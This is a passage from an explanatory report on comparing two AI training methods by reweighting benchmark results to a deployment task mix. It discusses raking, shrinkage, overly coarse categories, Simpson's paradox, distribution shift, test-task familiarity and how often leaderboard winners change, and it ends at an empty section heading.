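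Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, three models and three labelling budgets. It beat every alternative in all 72 combinations, with an average error variance about 5.5 times lower than with expert labels alone. But the tests only estimated one model's accuracy at a time, across levels of difficulty or similar features. The versions for paired gaps and deployment-weighted scores have proofs but no experiments. The tests also measured how well the method recovered results on a fixed pool of 500 questions. For a wider population of questions, the theoretical gain can't exceed 1/π, where π is the share of questions that experts label. When experts label 200 of the 500, that limit is 2.5, but the measured gain on the fixed pool was 5.4.

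### When the target mix is uncertain

A developer may know the share of each task type and the share of each language without knowing the share of each combination. Calibration weighting, also called raking, finds item weights that make the test set match both sets of shares. The usual procedure adjusts the weights to match the task type shares, then the language shares, and repeats the two steps until both match.

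Raking works if the effect in each combination is the sum of a task-type part and a language part, because D(q) then depends only on the separate shares of task types and languages. Otherwise it can fail badly. Suppose half the requests are coding, half are in languages other than English, and A leads by 10 points on non-English coding but ties on everything else. Non-English coding could be 0 to 50 per cent of requests, so A's true lead could be 0 to 5 points. If language and task type are unrelated in the benchmark, raking gives a lead of 2.5 points. If the benchmark has no non-English coding items, raking can still match both sets of shares exactly, but it gives a lead of zero.

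Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, use raking to estimate the errors of environmental maps, whose monitoring stations are often clustered in unrepresentative places. They weight the test cases to match the mapped area's separate distributions of environmental conditions and of distance to the nearest station. In their simulations, weighting removed much or nearly all of the bias as long as the test cases covered the conditions in the mapped area. An evaluator of training methods should likewise check that the test items cover the combinations of task characteristics in the target mix, as well as matching the total for each characteristic.

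Even a complete set of shares is an estimate if it comes from a sample of usage logs. With m randomly chosen requests, the sampling error in the shares adds a variance of about

(Σ qₖdₖ² − D(q)²)/m

to the comparison. For the deployment mix, 1,000 classified requests add a standard error of only 0.11 points. The table compares this with the other sources of error, assuming 20 per cent disagreement in every category and items collected in the deployment proportions.

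| Source of error | Data | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 14,200 pairs | 0.37 |
| Training runs | One per method | 0.85 |
| Task mix | 1,000 logged requests | 0.11 |
| All three | | 0.93 |

Classifying more requests would hardly improve the estimate, but choosing an unrepresentative sample could cause a much larger error. If last spring's logs overstate next year's chat share by 10 percentage points at the expense of coding, the estimate is off by 0.7 points however many requests the developer classifies. An interval based on the sample size doesn't account for that error, so the developer should also calculate the result for a range of plausible mixes.

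### Small categories

With 50 hazardous requests and 20 per cent disagreement, the estimated effect in that category has a standard error of about 6.3 points. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to report the category on its own, but it matters little for the deployment average, where the category's 5 per cent weight reduces the contribution to 0.3 points.

Partial pooling, or shrinkage, moves a noisy category estimate towards the average effect across categories. If μ is that average, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between categories and SEₖ is the standard error of d̂ₖ, the new estimate is

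λₖd̂ₖ + (1 − λₖ)μ, where λₖ = τ²/(τ² + SEₖ²).

Suppose the test estimate for hazardous requests is −6, μ is −1.67 (the plain average of the three invented effects) and τ is 5 points. Then λ is 25/(25 + 39.3), or 0.39, and the estimate moves from −6 to about −3.4. With 760 items it would move only to −5.6, because a more precise estimate is pulled less toward μ.

Shrinkage lowers the average error over many similar categories, and Zhang and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and others (2024) that applies it to small benchmark subgroups. It suits a benchmark like MMLU, where 57 subjects are enough to estimate τ and there is little reason to expect any particular subject to be unusual. Three categories are far too few to estimate τ, and results on chat and coding are weak evidence about how a model handles dangerous requests. Here the true effect is −6, so shrinkage would remove almost half of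 A's deficit from the estimate in the category where a mistake could do the most harm. For a safety limit, the evaluator should use the category's own estimate and collect enough items to make it precise.

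## When does reweighting by category give the wrong answer?

More test items reduce the sampling error in a target-weighted comparison, but they can't help if the methods differ by another amount in deployment. D(q) combines the deployment mix with effects from the benchmark, so it assumes that each within-category effect is the same in both places. If dₖ* is the effect in deployment, the error from this assumption is

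Σ qₖ(dₖ − dₖ*).

A change in a category's effect therefore shifts the reweighted result in proportion to that category's share. On the deployment mix of 30/65/5, B's lead of 1.05 points would disappear if the coding effect rose by about 1.6 points, from −3 to −1.4. The chat effect would have to rise by 3.5 points, and the effect on hazardous requests by 21. Coding is therefore the best category to check if a developer has time for only one.

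Reweighting assumes that the difference between the methods within each category stays the same, which is a weaker assumption than stable scores. If deployed coding tasks are harder than the benchmark's and both methods lose 20 points on them, the coding effect is still −3 and B still leads.

### Categories that are too coarse

Suppose half of the benchmark's coding items are short fixes, on which A leads by 2 points, and half are long tasks, on which A trails by 8. The average coding effect is −3 points, as before. But if only 20 per cent of deployed coding tasks are long, the coding effect in deployment is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.

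| Category | Effect | Share if coding is half long | Share if coding is 20% long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +4 | 30% | 30% |
| Short fixes | +2 | 32.5% | 52% |
| Long coding tasks | −8 | 32.5% | 13% |
| Hazardous requests | −6 | 5% | 5% |
| **D(q)** | | **−1.05** | **+0.90** |

A leads by 0.90 points in deployment, although B led by 1.05 on the reweighted benchmark. Even with the correct share of coding tasks and accurate coding scores for both methods, the evaluator would have wrongly chosen B. The two methods tie when long tasks make up about 34 per cent of deployed coding.

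A coarse category doesn't distort the reweighted result if the effect is the same for every kind of task inside it, or if those kinds occur in the same proportions on the benchmark and in deployment. Splitting the category helps only if the characteristic used to split it both changes the effect and differs in frequency between the benchmark and deployment. For example, if A trails by 3 points in every programming language, splitting by language doesn't change the result, even if customers use quite different languages from those in the benchmark.

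### Why finer categories don't settle the matter

An evaluator can split the categories further, but each split leaves fewer items per category. In a 1,000-item benchmark with 350 coding items, an even split gives 175 short fixes and 175 long tasks. If the methods disagree on 20 per cent of items, the 10-point gap between the effects on short fixes and long tasks has a standard error of 4.8 points, and the evaluator would detect it only a little over half the time. The effective sample size for the deployment mix also falls, from 711 to about 543, because short fixes now need a large weight.

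Splitting items by many characteristics leaves some categories empty. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 categories, and 1,000 items assigned to them uniformly at random would leave about 385 empty. Those categories lack common support, so the evaluator has to merge them with others or guess the missing effects.

Splitting a category further can reverse the result again. Suppose half of the benchmark's short fixes involve a single file, where A leads by 6 points, and half involve several files, where A trails by 2. If 80 per cent of deployed short fixes involve several files, A trails by 0.4 points on short fixes instead of leading by 2, and B again leads overall, by 0.35 points.

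In usage records, each method has its own task mix, and the conclusion can reverse every time the analyst divides the records by another factor. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) proves that such data can be constructed for any number of factors. In its three-factor example, one treatment succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall and the other 60 per cent. Dividing the records by one factor puts the first treatment behind in both groups (20 per cent against 35, and 89 against 94). Dividing by two factors puts it ahead in all four groups, and dividing by three puts it behind in all eight.

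Dai and Wang chose these numbers to make the reversals happen. The first factor puts 13 per cent of one treatment's records and 58 per cent of the other's in the same group, and some of the eight final groups contain well under 1 per cent of a treatment's records. The proof is a good reason not to trust a comparison merely because it uses many categories, but it doesn't show that repeated reversals are common. Such reversals can't occur when both methods are tested on the same benchmark items.

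Fine categories also give an analyst more chances to find a convenient result. Suppose the coding effect is really −3 for every kind of coding task, and an analyst tries 20 unrelated ways of halving the 350 coding items. About half the time, at least one split will show a gap of 10 points or more between the halves, as large as the gap between short fixes and long tasks. An analyst who finds a split this way should test it on new items before using it.

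### Algorithms that search for reversals

Several algorithms automate the search for categories. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) looks for pairs of variables where an outcome rises with the first variable overall but falls or stays level within groups defined by the second. *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018) fits a trend to the whole data set and to each subgroup, and reports a paradox if more than half of the subgroup trends are opposite in sign to the overall trend, which is a looser standard than for a Simpson reversal. It also tests whether a split is statistically significant, because subgroups can differ in important ways without any reversal. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) extends the search to data with many columns.

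A reversal found this way may still be misleading, because the algorithms search only for changes of sign, without information about causes. Teng and Lin (2026) try to address this in *De-paradox Tree*.

Teng and Lin's algorithm repeatedly divides the data in two. It first chooses splits that make the treated and untreated people in each group as similar as possible, then searches these groups for subgroups that would do better with opposite treatments. In a test where Teng and Lin planted two unusual subgroups, the algorithm found both and chose the correct characteristic for all five splits. A rival method chose wrong characteristics two or three times and found neither subgroup.

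The tree is valid only if every characteristic it may split on is suitable to adjust for, which the user has to decide beforehand. For training methods, that rules out characteristics that training can change, such as answer length. When two methods have run on the same benchmark, their task mixes already match, so the tree is useful only for finding opposite effects in different groups of tasks. It could show that A is better at short fixes and worse at long tasks if someone had recorded each task's length. The developer would still need usage data to learn that long tasks are rarer in deployment.

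### Data that change inside a category

Even a well-chosen category can keep the same name while its contents change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a deployed model's current performance before the true outcomes are known. Its main example is a model that predicts which music-service subscribers will cancel. If the records show that listening has fallen, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the company's software may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening history and recorded their listening as zero, in which case the subscribers haven't changed.

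Leest and colleagues created both situations and estimated the model's F1 score in three ways. The first assumed that the score hadn't changed. The second reweighted older records, whose outcomes were known, to match the new data. The third, optimal transport, paired new records with similar old ones and copied the old outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate, on F1's scale of 0 to 1.

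| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive subscribers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the population changed, but worse than not reweighting when the data were faulty. After the fault, many people with zero recorded listening were active and unlikely to cancel. Reweighting gave more influence to old records with zero listening, but those belonged to people who really had stopped listening.

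A faulty request classifier could cause the same kind of error. Suppose the true deployment mix matches the benchmark's, 60/35/5, so that A leads by 1.05 points. If a faulty update makes the classifier label half of the chat requests as coding, the logs will show 30/65/5, and an evaluator who reweights to those shares will conclude that B leads by 1.05 points. This is wrong because the evaluator still uses the benchmark's coding effect of −3, although the requests now labelled "coding" include so much chat that A leads on them by about 0.2 points.

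Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on the old records before testing the model on them. If the matching now fails for half of the subscribers, the analyst deletes the listening data for a random half of the old records and fills the gaps as the company's software does. The analyst then reweights, using only characteristics that the fault didn't affect. Across twelve public data sets with missing-data faults, this combination reduced the average error in estimated F1 to 0.026, compared with 0.040 for reweighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave the most accurate estimate of F1.

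The method can correct only for changes that somebody has noticed and can reproduce. In a twelve-week illustration with the music service, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons that Leest and colleagues couldn't establish. All the faults in the experiments were simulated and the models used tabular data, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to language models. The experiments also estimate one model's score, whereas a fault that shifts the estimated scores of two methods equally would leave the difference between them unchanged.

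### When people use the answers

Deployment can also differ from a benchmark in how people use the model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomized trial by Bean and others in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. Given a complete description written by doctors, the models identified the condition 95 per cent of the time. Participants who consulted the models identified it 34 per cent of the time, no better than people without a model.

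| Test conditions | Accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' descriptions, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' descriptions, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients' descriptions, conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Real users make the final decision | 34% | 30 |

Every row is in the same category, medical diagnosis, so changing the weight on medical questions wouldn't have predicted any of the fall. Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to "task assumptions", which an evaluator can test with samples of real conversations and correct with a better benchmark. They attribute the other 30 to "outcome assumptions", such as that people will follow the model's advice. Testing those requires an experiment with users.

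The split between the first two steps depends on their order. Changing to conversations first and patients' own descriptions second could give different figures from 19 and 12, although their total would be the same. All the figures come from one trial, and Raman and colleagues don't expect them to generalise.

The trial is indirect evidence for choosing between training methods. The difference between two methods could stay the same despite a fall of 61 points, but it could also change a lot. For example, a method that teaches a model to ask good follow-up questions would gain nothing on the one-message test but might gain a lot in conversation. Another study reviewed by Raman and colleagues shows how an evaluator could miss this. Health workers rated notes written with a language model's help more favourably, but the model didn't improve their decisions about which patients to test.

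Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing who wrote the items, whether the items contain all the necessary information, whether they involve conversation, and what counts as success. Nobody has yet tested whether these cards improve decisions, but developers can use them to spot a mismatch with little effort before collecting any data.

After that, the developer can run both methods on a sample of deployed tasks and compare the effects with the benchmark's. The developer would need about 6,000 deployed coding tasks to have 80 per cent power to detect a change in the coding effect large enough to erase B's lead, assuming 20 per cent disagreement. About 1,300 chat tasks would be enough, because the chat effect would have to change by more to erase the lead.

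### Preparation for the test

A method can also do well on a benchmark because it prepares models for that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to a model's training data, or choosing the data by how much it raises benchmark scores. Training on the test's own questions is a different practice, and is generally regarded as cheating.

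The study covered 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, none of which had been fine-tuned as assistants. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about 0.5 points on each test, which was not statistically significant. The lead shrank mainly because the older models improved far more with fine-tuning.

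The newer models might have been better in some other way that practice happened to hide, so the team also deliberately created an advantage. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice material, which put the copies ahead of the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice reduced each gap to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format produced similar gaps. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, usually score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage on either test in that form. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by likely continuations cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Most of their MMLU lead therefore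 seems to come from being better at multiple-choice questions, and is unlikely to come from memorised answers.

An advantage of this kind can disappear in deployment, and reweighting doesn't remove it because it is already part of the effect in each category. On the benchmark mix, A leads by 1.05 points overall and by 4 on chat. If more than 1.75 of those 4 points come from practice with the benchmark's format, and users' requests are formatted differently, B is the better method even for the same 60/35/5 mix.

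Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The adjustment suits a developer who is choosing a model to fine-tune further. It is less suitable for a developer who will deploy the model as it is, because users will get the unadjusted model, and preparation for the test helps them if their requests resemble the test. The adjustment can also remove the effect under study. If method A adds mathematics problems to the training data, giving both models 600,000 more such problems will hide much of A's effect, whether or not A made the model better at mathematics.

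The result also depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the collection. They propose a form of practice that needs no separate training set. The model first does reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its attempts. Changing the first question altered accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

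Wang and Heckel then compared training methods. On mathematics tests, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning by various teams scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model in published results. After all the models had the additional training, the gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept a consistent lead.

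Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the models was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like some of the methods they compare, so the original model may have caught up because it received similar training. The experiment is good evidence that a short period of practice can replace most of those methods' gains on these tests, but weaker evidence about whether the gains would help someone who used the fine-tuned models as released.

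*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam instead. Developers would have to submit a finished model before seeing the tasks, and the organisers would publish everything afterwards. The paper cites a drop of up to 13 per cent in some models' accuracy on new problems written to resemble GSM8K's. A sealed exam prevents developers from training models on its exact questions, but they could still prepare for its format if they could guess it.

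### Allowing for random change

Some differences between a benchmark and deployment have no single cause that an evaluator could find and correct. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) therefore divides the shift into a systematic part and a random part. The systematic part is a stable change in known characteristics, such as a hospital having older patients, and reweighting corrects for it. The random part makes many small groups of cases slightly more or less common, with no preferred direction, and can also change the outcomes of otherwise similar cases. The paper treats the random part as extra variance.

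Suppose an evaluator has collected n paired items in the deployment proportions. If only random change remains, the variance of the estimated difference between A and B is about

(1/n + δ²)s²,

where s² is the variance of the paired differences and δ² measures the strength of the random change. With 14,200 items and 20 per cent disagreement, the standard error is 0.37 points if δ² is zero. If δ² is 1/2,000, it is about 1.07 points, larger than B's lead of 1.05. Even an unlimited number of items would leave a standard error of 1 point.

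The analyst can estimate δ² without deployment scores by comparing characteristics visible in both sets of tasks, such as length, language and topic. If their averages differ between the sets by more than sampling error would explain, the excess is an estimate of δ². A characteristic that differs much more than the others has probably changed systematically and should be included in the weights.

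Reweighting on every visible difference would add noise, because some of the differences are accidental. For the random part, Jin and Rothenhäusler instead pool the two sources. A statistical model predicts the outcome from a task's characteristics, and the analyst averages its predictions over both the benchmark and the deployed tasks. With n_s benchmark items and n_t deployed tasks, the best weight for the benchmark's average is

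(1/n_t)/(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²).

With 1,000 of each and a δ² of 1/1,000, the benchmark's average gets a third of the weight and the deployment average gets two-thirds. Without random change, each would get half. A correction based on the benchmark's actual outcomes then accounts for errors in the predictions.

On three data sets collected at multiple sites, the new estimates had a lower mean squared error than reweighting alone. Their intervals also contained the true value more often where the reweighting intervals had missed it too often. None of the data involved language models. The method also assumes that random change affects outcomes about as strongly as it affects the visible characteristics.

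Reweighting by category also assumes that the remaining differences have no consistent direction. This assumption fails if one method was prepared for the test, which favours it every time, or if a faulty classifier keeps making the same mistake. Treating either problem as random widens the interval but leaves the estimate biased.

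## How often does the winner change on real benchmarks?

Changing the task weights in a real benchmark often moves scores by several points, but published results contain few clear changes of winner. In many apparent changes, the methods' scores are so close that chance could explain which one is ahead. A change of winner is well supported only if each method leads on one of the two mixes by more than the measurement error in that lead.

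### Agents on public leaderboards

Huang tested whether the rankings on public agent leaderboards change under different weights. He called a pair of agents "underpowered" if the 95 per cent interval for the gap between them included zero or the gap was under 2 points. He called a pair "target-sensitive" if the new weights clearly put the other agent ahead or clearly moved the gap by more than 2 points, which can happen without a change of winner. He called the remaining pairs "stable".

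| Leaderboard | New weights | Pairs | Stable | Target-sensitive | Underpowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top ten | Equal for 12 repositories | 45 | 5 | 1 | 39 |
| AgentRewardBench | Equal for three task groups | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| tau2-bench | Equal for three service domains | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, weighting each repository equally changed the estimated gap between the two agents by at least 1 point in 38 of the 45 pairs, by at least 2 points in 31 and by at least 5 points in 7. Among all 134 submissions, the largest change in a single score was 12.0 points. For most pairs, though, the data are not enough to tell which agent is better under the new weights.

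Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, one of two submissions tied for first place in the table, solved 79.2 per cent of the tasks, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8 per cent. When each repository has equal weight, TRAE leads by 78.0 to 76.8. But the interval for each reweighted score is more than 14 points wide, and the 1.2-point gap is below Huang's 2-point margin, so the evidence fits a tie as well as it fits a new winner.

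Some of the 39 underpowered pairs may include real changes of winner that 500 tasks are too few to detect. At 20 per cent disagreement, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900 tasks, nearly eight times as many as the benchmark contains.

Even the five stable pairs are less certain than the label suggests, because Huang's intervals for individual pairs do not account for the number of comparisons. When he used wider intervals designed to hold for all 45 pairs at once, all of them included zero. Readers can still rely on the individual interval for a stable pair if they chose that pair in advance, but not if they found it by searching the top ten for a clear winner.

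On AgentRewardBench, changing the grader had more effect than changing the mix. Huang analysed 1,302 runs by four web agents. According to expert graders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate. It still led GPT-4o, with 30.0 per cent against 27.6, when the three task groups that all the agents had attempted were weighted equally. GPT-4o did better on one of those groups, AssistantBench, so it would lead in a mix with enough AssistantBench tasks. But when Huang drew 1,000 sets of weights close to equal, Claude came first in every draw, although its lead was below about 1.7 points in a tenth of them.

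When GPT-4o-mini replaced the experts as the judge, GPT-4o ranked first. This judge overstated the agents' success by 7.9 points on average, while an automatic functional check understated it by 8.6. Each substitute reversed one of the six pairwise results. Reweighting can't correct these reversals, because the graders disagree about whether the same runs succeeded.

On tau2-bench, weighting airline, retail and telecom tasks equally changed the agents' scores by at most 2.2 points, while counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised them by 17.7 to 20.4 points. o4-mini's success rate on telecom tasks ranged from 42.1 to 98.9 per cent across four ways of running the test. Comparing two agents' task mixes is therefore not very informative unless the agents were run with the same settings.

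Huang also examined two leaderboards with less detailed records. The top entry on DataAgentBench, which tests agents on questions about data, stayed first when each data set counted equally. Scores moved by up to 9.2 points, though, and 10 of 28 pairs were underpowered. The top entry on the Open Agent leaderboard also stayed first, and all 66 pairs among the top 12 were stable. Because that leaderboard releases only aggregate scores, Huang could compare results across groups of tasks but couldn't estimate the uncertainty from individual items.

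### Fifteen models on MMLU

The clearest case of a stable ranking comes from PromptEval, a public collection of results for 15 language models on MMLU. Each model answered 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt. Hait scored the models on the three mixes from his resampling experiment, the third of which doubles the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order on all three mixes. The table shows the top five.

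| Model | Equal subjects | By number of questions | Extra science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 79.69 | 79.55 | 77.62 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 69.87 | 68.90 | 67.11 |
| Falcon-180B | 68.07 | 67.41 | 64.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.28 | 64.16 | 62.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.36 | 62.30 | 60.55 |

Moving from equal weights to extra weight on science lowers all five scores by 2.1 to 3.3 points. These drops are larger than some of the gaps between neighbouring models, but the order doesn't change because the models score low on the same subjects. No gap between neighbours in the top five changes by more than 1 point across the three mixes.

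Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the top model, beats second-placed Mixtral in every subject, by 0.3 to 31.6 points, so it wins on every possible mix of the 57 subjects, not just the three compared here. The order of lower-ranked pairs may depend on the mix. Mixtral leads Falcon by only 1.5 to 2.4 points on the three mixes, and a mix dominated by Falcon's best subjects might reverse their order.

Hait describes the three mixes as deliberately similar. Doubling the weight of the scientific subjects raises their combined share from 40.4 to 57.5 per cent, which is a substantial change, but every subject keeps some weight. The models also differ a lot in size and ability. Two versions of one model that differ only in their final stage of training would usually score much closer together, so a smaller change in the mix could reverse their order.

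### Training that helps in one context and hurts in another

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* contains a more convincing case of mix dependence, in a comparison of models before and after a single round of training. The researchers trained three models with DPO on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. They then tested whether bias on other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance, had changed.

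Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. They describe two people without giving enough information to say, for example, which of them did something wrong, so the right answer is always some version of "unknown". The other half supply the missing information, and the right answer is a particular person. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* reports that accuracy across both halves rose for every model and every attribute, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models.

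| Model | Ambiguous (points) | Enough information (points) | Both together (points) | Ambiguous share at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 | 78% |

The last column applies the formula for D(q) to the two contexts. For Llama, the training raises accuracy on a mix with 50 per cent ambiguous questions and lowers it on a mix with more than 59 per cent. A model that became more likely to name a person would show this pattern, since naming a person is right in one context and wrong in the other. The results don't test that explanation, and the models didn't show the pattern for every attribute. On the held-out gender questions, for example, accuracy rose or stayed about the same in both contexts.

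Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell in only eight of the 27 combinations of a model and an attribute other than gender. The fall was statistically significant in five: physical appearance in all three models, and sexual orientation and disability status in Llama. In the other 19 combinations, the trained model was better in both contexts, so it would score higher than the original model under any mix of the two.

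Mistral's figures depend partly on how the researchers treated invalid answers. Mistral gave valid answers to 1,471 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance before the training and 1,575 afterwards. The reported accuracies leave out invalid answers, so the denominator changed with training. If invalid answers count as wrong, the loss on ambiguous questions shrinks from 11.0 points to 7.6 and the gain on the other questions grows to 29.6. The winner still depends on the mix, but ambiguous questions must then make up about 80 per cent of it, rather than 70, before the training lowers overall accuracy.

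Some of the reported statistics need checking, since they include an impossible p-value of 1.611. Such errors are unlikely to explain the main losses for Mistral and Llama, which are 11 and 14 points on about 788 questions. A more serious weakness is that the researchers describe only one DPO run per model, so the results can't separate the effect of gender training in general from the effects of those three runs.

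### Two training methods from the same base model

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares several methods for the final stage of training, using the same models, data and code. They include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate reference answers, and SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from those that score above the group's average. Li trained the models on GSM8K problems and tested them on new GSM8K problems and on MATH, which is harder. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO beat SFT on GSM8K, but SFT scored slightly higher on MATH.

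| Weights (GSM8K / MATH) | SGRPO | SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 58.00 | 54.36 | +3.64 |
| MATH only | 26.58 | 27.04 | −0.46 |
| Equal, 50 / 50 | 42.29 | 40.70 | +1.59 |
| By number of questions, 21 / 79 | 33.14 | 32.74 | +0.40 |
| Mostly MATH, 5 / 95 | 28.15 | 28.41 | −0.26 |

SGRPO leads when GSM8K makes up more than about 11 per cent of the mix, which is 0.46/(3.64 + 0.46), and SFT leads when the share is lower. The evidence for this switch is weak, because SFT's 0.46-point lead on MATH is only about half its standard error, even with 5,000 questions. If SGRPO is in fact as good as SFT on MATH, no mix favours SFT.

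The break-even mix is therefore very uncertain. If we treat the two models' MATH answers as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the MATH gap runs from SFT leading by 2.2 points to SGRPO leading by 1.3. With a 2.2-point lead on MATH, SFT would win whenever GSM8K made up less than about 38 per cent of the mix, but if SGRPO led by 1.3, SFT would never win. This range doesn't include error in the GSM8K gap or variation between training runs on MATH, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

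The five methods span 19.33 points on GSM8K, the task they were trained on, but only 0.54 on MATH, which is harder. Li describes the change in order between the two tests as a ranking inversion, partly because SimPO, a variant of DPO, rises from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, but the differences on MATH are too small to distinguish the methods. A mix with more MATH therefore makes the choice of method matter less, but doesn't necessarily change the winner.

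Model size had a larger effect than the mix. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT beat SimPO on GSM8K by 54.36 to 38.67. At 7 billion, SimPO won by 85.82 to 76.42. Most of SimPO's lead seems to come from formatting, because the scoring rule accepts an answer only in a particular form. Under a lenient rule that looks for the answer anywhere in the output, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower and SFT 3.9 points higher, so SimPO's lead fell from 9.4 points to about 0.6. A developer whose users don't care about the format would have little reason to prefer either method.

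Li also compared 20 versions of DPO on GSM8K, with five runs of each. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. This is weak evidence that the other versions are equally good. The original's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs, so five runs per method would usually be too few to detect a gap of less than about 3 points, even without the correction.

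### Methods that win everywhere

When one method is much better than another, its lead often holds across categories. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) applied several training methods to one 14-billion-parameter model and tested the resulting models on seven kinds of causal question. SFT beat DPO on all seven, by 5.2 to 31.4 points. SFT must therefore lead by at least 5.2 points on any mix of these questions.

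In the same results, however, DPO raised average accuracy by only 1.4 points over the model it started from. It raised accuracy by 1.8 to 7.6 points on four kinds of question and lowered it by 0.6 to 3.6 points on three. A developer who mainly needed answers to those three kinds might do better without DPO, although losses this small could easily be due to chance.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models to obey instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. It compared DPO with GRPO, the method on which SGRPO is based, using the same prompts and two different starting models. GRPO did better on both IFEval and IFBench, two tests of instruction following, so weighting the two tests differently wouldn't change the winner.

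In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that how DPO gets its training answers can matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it learns from answers collected before training begins. Online DPO keeps generating new answers from the latest version of the model. When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, offline DPO scored lower than both online DPO and GRPO on three mathematics tests and two chat tests.

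Online DPO and GRPO were much closer, differing by at most 0.8 points on each of the three mathematics tests. One method led on two tests and the other led on the third, but the standard errors ranged from 0.5 to 5.2 points, so these results are best treated as ties.

The chat results include a better-supported change of winner. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, online DPO led on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two collections of chatbot requests, so it wins on every mix of the two. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still led on AlpacaEval, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4, and the 95 per cent intervals for those two scores don't overlap. The winner then depends on the mix, with GRPO ahead if Arena-Hard gets 70 per cent of the weight and online DPO ahead if AlpacaEval does.

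These results are good evidence about these particular trained models, but weaker evidence about the methods, because the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Combining the chat scores with the mathematics scores from the main experiments wouldn't be valid, because Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate models for the two kinds of task, so no single model produced both sets of scores.

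The training data can also matter more than the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared SFT and five methods that learn from preferences when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. In one experiment, the preference data came from summaries of Reddit posts and the test used news articles. Training on synthetic news examples written by a larger model often improved the results more than changing the method did. With these examples, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries after plain SFT beat the human-written ones in 83.4 per cent of an AI judge's comparisons, the highest rate for that model, but its outputs became less varied. A developer who expects more tasks in a category where the model is weak may therefore gain more from new training data than from switching methods.

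### Why these results don't give a rate

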